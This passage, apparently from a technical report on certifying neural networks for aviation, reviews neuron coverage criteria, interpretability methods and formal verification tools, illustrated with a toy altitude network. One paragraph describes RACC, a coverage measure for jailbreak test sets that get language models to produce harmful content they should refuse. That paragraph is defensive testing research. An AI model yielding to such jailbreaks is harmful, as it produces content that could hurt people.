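In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a criterion called Neural Coverage (NLC) to correct these weaknesses. They objected that thresholds and sections divide a neuron's continuous output artificially, and that most criteria treat neurons as independent although neurons in a layer work together. They listed eight requirements for a good criterion, including that it describe continuous outputs precisely, account for correlations between neurons, and need no settings chosen by the tester. By their analysis, only NLC meets all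 eight.

NLC measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary over the tests. Variance does this for one neuron, and covariance measures how two neurons vary together:

```
layer coverage = sum of |covariance| over all ordered pairs of neurons
    / (number of neurons in the layer)²
NLC = sum of the layer coverages
```

The pairs include each neuron with itself, which gives its variance. For the altitude network's hidden layer, the tests (10, 0) and (0, 10) give a coverage of 11.1. Adding (8, 7), for which the network wrongly returns −4, lowers the coverage to 10.3. The new test turns on h3 for the first time, but it also makes the outputs of h1 and h2 less spread out on average.

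Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a measure that can fall when a test is added is not a coverage criterion, because a new test cannot undo what earlier tests exercised. Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and proposed updating the value only when a test raises it, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, if (8, 7) comes last, it is ignored and coverage stays at 11.1. If it comes first, all three tests count and the final value is 10.3.

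To see how much this matters, Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times and recalculated NLC each time for three networks on each of two image datasets. The gap between the highest and lowest values was 0.8 to 4.2 percent on the dataset of small colour pictures and 7.5 to 10.4 percent on ImageNet. An assessor who received two such figures might think that one test set was more thorough, although both contained the same images.

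NLC also has no maximum, unlike statement coverage, which stops at 100 percent, so no value of NLC means that testing is complete. Yuan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They answered that coverage of networks isn't directly comparable to coverage of software, and that developers should make NLC as high as they can. A test generator can use that advice, but it does not help anyone decide when to stop testing.

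Adding up coverage across layers can also mislead, because a layer with large outputs can dominate the total. In the altitude network, if the output y counts as a layer, the test (8, 7) raises that layer's coverage from 0 to 43.6, more than four times the hidden layer's value. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer accounted for over 89 percent of the total in every case they measured. They suggest reporting each layer separately.

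They also criticise how Yuan and colleagues compared NLC with older criteria. Since nobody knows the true quality of a test set, Yuan and colleagues relied on rankings they assumed to be correct. For example, they assumed that 10,000 real test images should have higher coverage than 1,000 images with small adversarial changes that left the network's answers the same. Only NLC ranked the sets this way, which they counted in its favour. But such changes push images closer to the point where the network changes its answer, so the altered images may be good tests.

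Kim and colleagues checked this with mutants, copies of a network with deliberately inserted faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the 101 mutants, and the altered ones exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that altered images are better, but it undermines the assumption that they must be worse.

In their review, Kim and colleagues do accept that NLC can be useful for guiding the generation of new tests, and they describe Yuan and colleagues' experiment on this use as properly designed. They point to surprise coverage as a better model for a criterion. It makes an unlimited measure finite by setting bounds and counting buckets, though NLC was meant to avoid chosen settings of this kind. Kim and Yoo, who co-wrote the review, helped devise surprise coverage.

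A criterion can also pass all of the review's formal tests and still be poor evidence. Plain neuron coverage never falls when someone adds a test, does not depend on the order of the tests, and cannot exceed 100 percent. Yet it reaches 100 percent on test sets that miss the altitude network's fault.

### Measuring outputs or concepts instead

If neurons are a poor guide, testers can measure the variety of the network's outputs instead. Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Fuzzing the brain* on networks for visual prostheses, which convert camera images into electrical pulses for electrodes in the eye or the brain. These devices have requirements that a computer can check from the output alone. The charge at each electrode, the total current and the number of active electrodes must stay within limits, and each pulse must fit into the time available. One of the retinal networks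 sets the strength, frequency and duration of the pulses at 225 electrodes, and their total current must stay below 6 milliamperes.

Downing and colleagues compared eleven coverage metrics for guiding a fuzzer, which altered images and kept those that raised coverage as starting points for further changes. Five of the metrics count neurons, and six were new. They also tested four simple strategies that use no coverage, and gave every metric and strategy the same running time. They scored both the number of violations and their diversity, because a tool can inflate the number by repeating one failure. One of the simple strategies found a very large number of violations with very little diversity by making many small changes to the image with the most violations.

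Two of the new metrics did best overall for both the retinal and the brain implants. One divides the range of each safety limit into sections, from far below the limit to well above it, and counts how many sections the tests reach. The other does the same for the range of each output. Testing with either metric found more violations, and more varied ones, than testing with the neuron metrics or random testing.

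The comparison somewhat favours the new metrics, because Downing and colleagues tuned those metrics' settings in short pilot runs but took the neuron metrics' settings from earlier work. Also, as expected, a search guided by closeness to a limit finds violations of that limit. But this is a good reason to use such a metric, since the engineers care about those limits. The experiments used simulated patients and no real implants.

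Unlike neuron metrics, these metrics are also linked to requirements. If no test brought an electrode above 90 percent of its charge limit, an engineer can understand the gap and ask whether any realistic image would do so. However, the method works only for requirements that concern the output alone. In the altitude network, a rule that distances cannot be negative exposes the error for (8, 7), where the output is −4, but not the error for (8, 4), where the output of 2 looks normal.

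For language models, *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces neuron counts with internal signals related to safety. It studies jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful content it should refuse. Some older criteria require recording the range of every neuron over the whole training set, which is impractical for models with billions of parameters. Most of what the neurons encode also has nothing to do with safety, and almost any change of wording alters their outputs. A tester could therefore raise neuron coverage by adding harmless prompts or rephrasing old ones.

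RACC first uses a small set of harmful prompts to find directions in the model's internal state that correspond to safety concepts. It then measures how well a test set covers those concepts and their combinations. Coverage is meant to rise when effective jailbreaks are added to the test set, but not when repeated or harmless prompts are. This makes the coverage figure more meaningful, but only for the kinds of harm that the initial prompts represent.

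### What an uncovered neuron shows

Coverage is also weakly correlated with faults in conventional software. Yang and colleagues note that studies have found code coverage to be a doubtful indicator of how effective a test set is. Kim and colleagues point out that one test that reveals a fault usually covers less code than a broad set of tests that all pass. Aviation authorities still require coverage for conventional code, which suggests that correlation with faults is not their only reason for requiring it.

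But DO-178C doesn't use coverage to predict how many faults remain. It uses coverage to find code that needs an explanation, and an engineer can usually tell which of the four in NASA's handbook applies by reading the code. The same explanations are conceivable for a neuron that no test turned on, but they are much harder to tell apart:

| Explanation | Line of code | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Essential, but the requirement is missing | The engineer reads the line and writes the requirement | The weights rarely reveal what the requirement would be |
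| The requirement exists, but the test is missing | The engineer writes the test from the requirement | A search may find an input that turns the neuron on, but not the requirement behind it |
| Extraneous or dead | The engineer deletes the line | Deleting the neuron changes no existing test result, but it may change other outputs |
| Active only in another configuration | The engineer shows what keeps the line from running | Someone has to prove that no valid input turns the neuron on |

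In the altitude network, an assessor could still work out the answer. The neuron h3 adds two altitudes and subtracts 10, no requirement involves a sum, and deleting h3 repairs the network. The assessor can follow this because h3's inputs are two quantities that people understand. In a deep network, a neuron may combine the outputs of hundreds of others, none of which has a name or an agreed meaning.

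A large network may also have no uncovered neurons for the assessor to investigate. At a threshold of 0, ResNet20 had none, yet it misclassified nearly a third of its test images. At a threshold of 0.75, 86 percent of its neurons were uncovered and would need an explanation. Neuron coverage therefore depends on the threshold the tester picks, whereas whether a line of ordinary code ran does not depend on such a choice.

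An unintended function also doesn't need its own neuron. Without h3, and with the output weight of h1 at 0.9, the altitude network still gives wrong answers. But once the tests had turned on both remaining neurons, no coverage report would single out either one.

An uncovered neuron is still worth investigating. Suppose the engineers never thought to distinguish low altitudes from high ones, and all their tests came from flights below 5,000 feet. A check of the domain would find no gap, because nobody had defined the missing category. Neuron coverage would show that h3 had never been on, and gradient search would lead to the failing input (7, 5). The engineers could add this input as a test because the requirement gives its correct answer.

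## Can a network's internal parts be traced to requirements?

If engineers could describe the parts of a large network as easily as h3, they could link each part to a requirement, as they do with lines of code. They could then judge an uncovered neuron as easily as an uncovered line.

### Linking neurons to features

In 2017, Cheng and colleagues proposed that developers trace each neuron to a feature, meaning a condition under which the neuron can turn on, instead of tracing the specification to the code. In the altitude network, h1 traces to "the first aircraft is higher" and h2 to "the second aircraft is higher", and both features belong in any sensible breakdown of the requirement. The feature for h3 is "the altitudes add up to more than 10,000 feet". No requirement includes that condition, so h3 would be an orphan.

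Cheng and colleagues studied a network that predicts motion for a car on a highway. Its 84 inputs describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles in each direction and the road. Its output is a probability distribution over sideways speeds and forward accelerations. One safety requirement is that the network must never suggest a fast move to the left while another vehicle is there, so a useful trace would lead to neurons that react to a vehicle on the left. They found that techniques such as deconvolution, which works backward from a neuron to the input pattern that excites it, made the network only partly understandable. They did not report how many neurons they could match with a feature, and they checked the safety requirement by formal verification instead.

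A correct label is also incomplete, because it describes when a neuron turns on but not how the neuron affects the output. If the output weight of h1 changed from 1 to 0.9, "the first aircraft is higher" would still be the right label, but h1 would contribute a tenth too little.

### Explaining one decision at a time

Input attribution skips the neurons and scores how much each input contributed to one particular output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels. There are several ways to calculate them, and they can disagree even on the altitude network. Here are the scores for (8, 4), where the network returns 2 instead of 4:

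| Method | Score of x1 = 8 | Score of x2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | −8 |
| The same, with altitudes measured from 5,000 feet | 0 | 2 |
| Replacing the input with 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from (0, 0) | 6.7 | −4.7 |

*Gradient times input* multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it. Near (8, 4) the network computes 10 − 2·x2, so the rates are 0 and −2. The third method sets one altitude to zero and records how much the output changes. *Integrated gradients* averages each input's rate along a straight line from a starting point to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in that input. On the first five sixths of the line, h3 is off and the rates are 1 and −1, so x1 gets a large positive score.

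These calculations are all correct, but they measure different things. The second row is the most troubling for an assessor. If the altimeters measure from 5,000 feet and engineers adjust the bias of h3 to match, the network gives exactly the same outputs as before, but the score of the second altitude moves from −8 to 2.

Another reliability test replaces the trained weights with random ones. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a survey of neuroscience and AI, warns that heatmaps and methods that perturb the input reflect the network poorly when inputs differ from the training data, and that adversarial changes can make their results misleading. A certifier would most want an explanation in these situations.

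Attribution can still help with debugging. At (8, 4), a score of 0 for the higher aircraft strongly suggests that something is wrong. But at (4, 2), gradient times input gives 4 and −2, which add up to the correct answer and give no information about h3. Like a test, an explanation of one decision applies to one input, so even a thousand explanations don't establish how the network behaves on the rest of the domain. Such explanations may help a pilot or an accident investigator, which is closer to the purpose of EASA's explainability objectives.

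### Turning activation patterns into proved rules

Property inference extends an explanation from one input to a whole region. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, look for a pattern of neurons, some on and some off, that guarantees a certain output. The pattern may leave other neurons open. One of their two methods works as follows:

1. Choose a property of the output, and an input for which it holds.
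2. Record which neurons are on and off for that input.
3. Ask a solver to prove that every input with this pattern has the property.
4. Remove neurons from the pattern, starting with the last layer, for as long as the proof still succeeds.
5. Write the remaining pattern as inequalities on the inputs.

For the altitude network, suppose the property is that the output equals the difference between the altitudes, and start from (4, 2), where only h1 is on:

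```
h1 on:    x1 - x2 > 0
h2 off:   x2 - x1 <= 0
h3 off:   x1 + x2 - 10 <= 0
output:   y = (x1 - x2) + 0 - 0 = x1 - x2
```

This proves that the network returns x1 − x2, as required, whenever the first aircraft is higher and the altitudes add up to at most 10. This rule covers a quarter of the domain. The output is correct whenever h3 is off, so the solver can drop the conditions on h1 and h2, and the shorter rule covers half the domain. If engineers also try to drop the condition on h3, the proof fails and the solver can return a counterexample such as (8, 4).

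This procedure needs at most one solver call per layer plus one per neuron in the widest layer. For six hidden layers of 50 neurons, that is at most 56 calls, whereas trying every pattern would take exponential time. The second method avoids most of these calls. It runs many inputs through the network, learns a decision tree that predicts the output property from the neurons in one layer, and sends only the most promising patterns to the solver.

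Gopinath and colleagues tried this on one of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft, and on a small network for handwritten digits. They distinguish input rules, which are inequalities on the inputs, from layer patterns, which constrain the neurons of one layer. A layer pattern can combine many separate regions of inputs.

| Network | Rule | Known inputs covered |
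|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | One layer pattern for "clear of conflict" | 109,417 of 384,221 (28%) |
| ACAS Xu | 3,600 proved input rules for "clear of conflict" | 5,532 of 384,221 (1.4%) |
| Digits | The broadest of 22 input rules | 3,904 of 60,000 (6.5%) |

The first figure may be too high, because the team had to tighten the pattern twice before a proof succeeded, and the proved version may cover fewer inputs. The input rules are easier to read but very narrow. The 3,600 rules cover an average of about 1.5 known inputs and took roughly a minute each to prove. Ten of the 22 digit rules cover 12 images or fewer.

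A layer pattern can also link a requirement to the output, as a low-level requirement does. One ACAS Xu requirement states that the advice must be "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is at least 36,000 feet away and certain angles and speeds apply. Gopinath and colleagues proved that these conditions imply the pattern, and that the pattern implies the advice. The two proofs took seven minutes, while a direct proof took 31. But this pattern fixes 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, and nobody could read it as a requirement. For two other requirements, the original pattern covered only 69 and 58 percent of the known inputs in the relevant regions, so the team had to prove the rest in other ways.

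A more basic problem is that an inferred rule can be true of the network and still describe a fault. The same method proves that if the first aircraft is higher and the altitudes add up to more than 10, the altitude network returns 10 − 2·x2, which is the fault. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that inferred rules can act as formal specifications. In certification, that would repeat the mistake of a tester who starts from the code and accepts whatever the program outputs. Someone has to compare each rule with an independent requirement. Domain experts did this for some of the ACAS Xu rules, confirming, for example, that neither aircraft's speed matters when the two are 48,608 feet apart at certain angles.

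More recent results are mixed. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a newer version of the tool that also allows thresholds on neuron values. On another digit network, a rule for the digit 2 covered only 18 percent of the correctly classified 2s in the test data. In 20 minutes the solver ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the remaining three. A rule for the digit 5 covered 78 percent and took 15 seconds to prove, but it constrains the network's ten final scores, so it explains little more than the answer itself.

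Prophecy was also tried on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. A rule for recognising CLIP's errors on pictures of cars and trucks was right every time on the training data. On new pictures, only 36 percent of the cases the rule flagged were errors, and it found 8 percent of all the errors.

### Features and circuits

One reason why neurons make poor endpoints for a trace is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 turn on for rain, and neurons 1 and 3 for pedestrians. Neuron 1 then has no single meaning, but each combination does. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that engineers train to find such combinations. It rewrites the activations *a* of a layer as a list of features and then tries to rebuild *a* from the list:

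```
features = ReLU(E × a + b)
rebuilt  = D × features + c
loss     = squared difference between a and rebuilt
           + penalty for active features
```

Training determines the values of E, D, b and c. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any one input, which makes each feature more likely to have a single meaning. People or another language model then label a feature from the inputs that activate it most.

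The features differ greatly from the neurons. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, compared a random sample of features from its language model Claude 3 Sonnet with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 percent of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. In a model like this, tracing single neurons to features would miss most of the meaning.

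To find out how features combine to produce an output, researchers use a *transcoder*. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a transcoder imitates what a layer does to its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder only rebuilds activations. Researchers replace the model's layers of neurons with transcoders and run one input. They then fix every on/off state at its value for that input, which makes the calculation linear, just as the altitude network computes a linear formula within one activation pattern. The result is an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the inputs, the active features and the output, and whose edges show how strongly one node affects another. If we treat the hidden neurons of the altitude network as features, the graph for (8, 4) has an edge of 4 from h1 to the output and an edge of −2 from h3 to the output, while the graph for (4, 2) does not contain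 h3.

Transcoders are imperfect copies, so the graph also needs *error nodes* for whatever they fail to reproduce. Two scores measure how much of the calculation avoids these nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines them roughly as follows:

```
completeness score = share of the influence on a node that does not
    come directly from error nodes, averaged over the nodes
    (more influential nodes count for more)
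replacement score = share of the influence from inputs to output
    that travels only on paths without error nodes
```

The best method in that comparison scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement. Both scores describe the same graphs, but they differ because errors accumulate along a path. If 90 percent of the influence at each step comes from features, only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, avoids the errors over a five-step path. A developer could therefore accurately describe the model as 90 percent explained even though 38 percent of the influence on its output passes through unexplained parts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for this work, reports higher scores of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on two small language models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

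Even these scores apply to one input at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the researchers recalculate the error terms for each input, so the substitute model matches the original only on that input. The scope is narrower still in an image generator, where a graph in *DifFRACT* (2026) explains one feature at a single layer, position and step of the process, rather than a whole image.

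The graphs are also too big to read. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compresses each one into named groups of features, typically 30 to 50. To test the labels, researchers intervene on the labelled features and then, as a control, on the same number of randomly chosen features from the same layers. If the effect is the same, it isn't evidence that the labels are correct.

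### Testing a circuit

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that supposedly performs a particular task. The strongest evidence for circuits comes from narrow tasks, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). One such task is completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers found parts of a language model that detect the repeated name, suppress it, and copy the other one.

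Researchers commonly test a proposed circuit for three qualities:

- *Faithfulness*: with everything else switched off, the circuit behaves like the whole network.
- *Completeness*: the circuit and the network still behave alike after researchers remove the same parts from both. (This is a different idea from the completeness score of a graph.)
- *Minimality*: every part of the circuit makes a difference.

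Suppose engineers propose that h1 and h2 are the circuit for altitude differences and test this on flights below 5,000 feet. Switching off h3 doesn't change the network's output, so the circuit is faithful. If they remove h1 from both the circuit and the network, both return 0 for (4, 2), and removing h2 has the matching effect on (2, 4). The circuit passes all three tests because h3 is never on below 5,000 feet. At higher altitudes the faithfulness test fails, since the circuit correctly returns 4 for (8, 4) and the network returns 2. This failure would lead the engineers to the unintended function, but only if they test high altitudes.

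*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of the same weakness in a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. In a model that performs its task perfectly, one of two components called attention heads appears removable by a standard measure of importance. But this head adjusts to slight changes in the input, so removing it makes the model less robust. The paper proposes certificates that a finding about internal parts holds for every input within a stated distance of the original. This improves on findings for single inputs, but each certificate covers only a small region of the operational design domain.

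Labels have a similar problem. If engineers labelled the altitude network from low flights alone, h3 would have no label. A label that fits a feature's typical inputs may also not fit rare ones. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, where one searches for a concept that matches a fixed neuron. This lets them apply generalisation bounds to the labels and ask whether a different set of examples would produce the same label. But these bounds, like those for trained networks, assume that the examples resemble the inputs in operation.

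Transcoders raise a further difficulty for certification because their features belong to a second trained network that is not installed on the aircraft. A trace to a feature ends in this copy, and only the error terms connect the copy to the real weights. Some researchers avoid this by tracing through neurons instead. *ADAG* (2026) traces influence through a language model's own neurons, groups those that play similar roles, and uses software to describe each group in words. It leaves the model's forward calculation unchanged, so there is no copying error, but it drops neurons whose influence falls below a threshold.

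### Compact proofs

All of these tests depend on the inputs that someone chose. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows how to judge an explanation over all inputs by using it to prove how accurate the network is. The usual test of faithfulness switches off the unexplained parts or sets them to typical values, whereas a compact proof assumes they take the worst possible values. If the network must still answer correctly under that assumption, the explanation is good enough.

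In the altitude network, the explanation is that h1 and h2 together compute |x1 − x2|, and h3 is noise. The error is then at most the largest value of h3, which occurs when both altitudes are 10. If the bias of h3 were −19.9 instead of −10, h3 would never exceed 10 + 10 − 19.9 = 0.1, so every output would be within the tolerance of 0.2. This calculation would replace a million tests, although nobody has explained why h3 exists. With the original bias, h3 can reach 10, so the same calculation can't show that every output is within the tolerance.

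Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.9 percent accuracy across all 16.8 million possible sequences. The researchers then worked out that the networks give each number in the sequence a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number. The networks copy the numbers in proportion to these weights, so the largest usually dominates.

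This explanation makes shorter proofs possible. Because the network blends contributions in this way, correct answers on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, guarantee correct answers on more complicated ones. A proof that checks only the simple sequences needs about 4 million times fewer operations than testing every sequence, and it guarantees an average accuracy of 95 percent. Proofs that use more of the explanation need about 67 million times fewer operations, but the best of them guarantees only 70 percent.

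The gap between 95 and 99.9 percent consists of sequences that the network gets right but the proof cannot cover, about 770,000 of them for an average network. Worst-case assumptions also compound. When Gross and colleagues simplified several consecutive steps and assumed the worst about each small error, the total assumed error became orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the guarantee disappeared. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small in practice.

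In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Their networks add numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. They found that the layer approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. They used this to prove an upper bound on the approximation error without running all the inputs. The bound was 48 to 70 percent of the average size of the exact result, whereas the actual error was 3 to 5 percent. They say the bound is loose because they don't fully understand how the rectangles' errors cancel.

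*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examined 100 networks that combine two reorderings of five objects. Earlier researchers had explained how such networks work and tested their explanation by changing internal parts and watching the effect. A proof based on that explanation could not guarantee any accuracy above 0 percent for any of the 100 networks. The earlier tests were also weak evidence, because they gave similar results on a network for which the explanation could not be true. A proof based on a new explanation guaranteed accuracy near 100 percent for about half the networks, but only 0 percent for the rest. The researchers then found that many of the rest did work differently from the new explanation. They add that a low guarantee does not refute an explanation, since the proof may underestimate the network's accuracy.

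Compact proofs come closer to input-output traceability than heatmaps or circuit tests because they connect an explanation of the network's parts to the correctness of its outputs. But all three studies used tasks so small that a computer could check every input. In the last study, testing every input took 2.2 seconds and the proof took 0.75 seconds. The proofs also need a formula for the correct answer, such as "the largest of the four numbers", and nobody has such a formula for finding pedestrians in an image.

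### When the hazard is in the other 10 percent

A developer might present an assessor with an explanation that accounts for 90 percent of a network, as could happen with the altitude network when h3 has a bias of −14. If all pairs of altitudes are equally likely, h1 and h2 produce 90 percent of the hidden layer's total output, and both have clear links to the requirement. But the network exceeds its tolerance for 17 percent of pairs. For two aircraft at 10,000 feet, it returns −6 instead of 0, and h3 alone produces that output.

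This doesn't show in the average because h3 is off for most pairs and large for a few. Explanations of real networks may well have the same bias. Researchers find and label features mostly with common inputs, so behaviour that appears only on rare inputs is more likely to stay unexplained. DO-178C has no provision for leaving a tenth of an ordinary program unexplained, and a single added line was enough to silence the gear alarm.

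An assessor can still use a partial explanation to find faults. It may expose an unintended function, as the label of h3 does. The assessor can also use it to choose inputs for extra tests, such as those for which the error nodes carry an unusually large share of the influence.

To conclude that the network meets its requirement, however, the assessor needs to know the largest effect that the unexplained part can have on the output for any input in the domain. If that effect is 0.1, the altitude network is safe to accept, but if it is 6, even an explanation of 99 percent would not help. With the bias of −14, a proof could still cover every pair of altitudes that adds up to at most 14.2, and engineers would know exactly which 17 percent of pairs to fix or to exclude from the operational design domain. So far, the studies of compact proofs have obtained such limits only for small artificial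 tasks.

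## What can formal verification prove about all inputs?

Compact proofs start from a person's explanation of a network, but most formal verification tools need no explanation. They take the weights, a region I of inputs and a set O of permitted outputs, and try to prove one statement:

`for every input x in I, the output f(x) lies in O`

The tool searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in I whose output lies outside O. If it finds one, the engineers have a failing test. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in I, including untested ones. The tool can also run out of time before it does either.

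For the altitude network, the permitted outputs depend on the input. Engineers can still use this form if they add a few neurons that compute |x1 − x2| and subtract it from y. The output is then the error, and O is the range from −0.2 to 0.2.

### Bounding the outputs

Suppose both aircraft fly at or below 4,000 feet, so that I is the box [0, 4] by [0, 4]. *Interval bounds* carry the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network:

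```
x1 - x2       lies in [-4, 4],    so h1 lies in [0, 4]
x2 - x1       lies in [-4, 4],    so h2 lies in [0, 4]
x1 + x2 - 10  lies in [-10, -2],  so h3 = 0
y = h1 + h2 - h3                  lies in [0, 8]
```

This short calculation covers every pair of altitudes in the box and proves that h3 never turns on there. But the upper bound of 8 is twice the largest actual output, because the calculation allows h1 and h2 to be 4 at the same time even though they are never on together.

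Verification researchers call this method abstraction, because it replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler, larger one. It never misses a violation, but it can raise false alarms. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* compares it to rounding up prices in a shop. If four items cost €14.20 in total, rounding each price up to a whole euro gives €16, so a shopper with €15 would wrongly expect to run short. Rounding up to half euros gives €15, which removes the false alarm.

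The interval bounds get looser from layer to layer. Urban's example network has six inputs, including an aircraft's weight and speed, and 12 hidden neurons in four layers. If every input lies between −1 and 1, the bounds allow values up to 6 in the first hidden layer and up to 1,054 in the fourth. The property requires the difference between the two outputs to be positive, but the bounds only place it between −6,171 and 5,000, so they can't prove or disprove the property.

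### Splitting into cases

Considering cases separately removes the slack. If x1 is at least x2, the sum of h2 is never positive, so h2 is off and the network computes x1 − x2, which lies between 0 and 4. The case where x2 is higher is symmetric. The two cases together give the exact output range, [0, 4].

In each case the network's formula is the same as the formula for the correct answer, so the error is zero throughout the box. The range alone doesn't prove the requirement, since a network that always returned 3 would also stay within [0, 4].

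In the full domain, each case divides again, depending on whether h3 is on:

| Case | Network computes | Correct answer | Output minus correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ x2, sum at most 10 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | 0 |
| x2 ≥ x1, sum at most 10 | x2 − x1 | x2 − x1 | 0 |
| x1 ≥ x2, sum above 10 | 10 − 2·x2 | x1 − x2 | 10 − x1 − x2 |
| x2 ≥ x1, sum above 10 | 10 − 2·x1 | x2 − x1 | 10 − x1 − x2 |

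Every formula in the table is linear, so a linear programming solver can find the largest error in each case. The network is exact wherever the altitudes add up to 10 or less. Its largest error is 10, at (10, 10).

A tool can also split the inputs instead of the neurons. Cutting the box [0, 4] by [0, 4] at 2,000 feet in both directions gives four smaller boxes, each with interval bounds of [0, 4]. This works well when there are few inputs. An image has too many, so tools for image networks mostly split on neurons.

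### Reluplex and the collision avoidance networks

A ReLU network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so every known method is slow on some networks. The Reluplex tool avoids most of the case splits in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, by treating each neuron's sum and output as separate variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU relation between them.

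For example, to find out whether h3 can ever output 0.3 or more, a search of this kind could go as follows:

1. Start with both altitudes at 0, which makes the sum of h3 −10.
2. Set the output of h3 to 0.3, although this doesn't match its sum.
3. Repair the mismatch by raising the sum to 0.3, which requires x1 + x2 = 10.3.
4. Set x1 to 10.3. This is outside the domain, so lower it to 10 and raise x2 to 0.3.
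5. Update h1 and h2 to match, which gives 9.7 and 0.

The search did not have to split to find the input (10, 0.3), where the network returns 9.4 instead of 9.7. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times, and it tightens the bounds on each neuron as it goes. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the neurons was often enough for the bounds to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

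They tested the tool on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has a total of 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the network advises the option with the lowest score. Developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such simulations can't rule out a wrong answer between the tested inputs.

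Here are the results for ten properties, with the total running time:

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | proved | 8 and 3 |
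| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in a particular region | 1 each | proved | 50, 28 and 6 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | false | 11 |

These networks were an order of magnitude larger than any that earlier methods could verify. The best of five general-purpose solvers answered only three of eight much simpler questions about the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

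### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now compare their verification tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. It still includes the ACAS Xu problems, with the first four properties extended to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. Part of the gain over 2017 comes from faster hardware.

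The winner was α,β-CROWN, which had also won the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Like other leading tools, it combines splitting with bounds that are tighter than intervals. If a neuron's sum s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output can't rise above the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve:

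`ReLU(s) ≤ u × (s - l) / (u - l)`

For h1 on the box [0, 4] by [0, 4], s is x1 − x2. For h2 it is the negative of that. Both lie between −4 and 4, so:

```
h1 ≤ (4 + s) / 2
h2 ≤ (4 - s) / 2
h1 + h2 ≤ 4
```

The two s terms cancel, and the upper bound drops from 8 to 4, the exact value, without any splitting. Graphics processors can calculate such bounds for many cases at once.

Good bounds help a lot but do not replace splitting. A deliberately simple entry in the 2026 competition looked for counterexamples and calculated linear bounds, but never split. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. On ACAS Xu, the simple entry proved 54 of the 139 true properties.

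The size of the network matters less than the size of the region in which a property has to hold:

| Problems in 2026 | Parameters per network | Inputs | Region for each proof | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of simple control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | the whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | part of the state space | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | mostly around single data points | 62 of 62 |
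| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | tiny changes to one picture | 160 of 200 |

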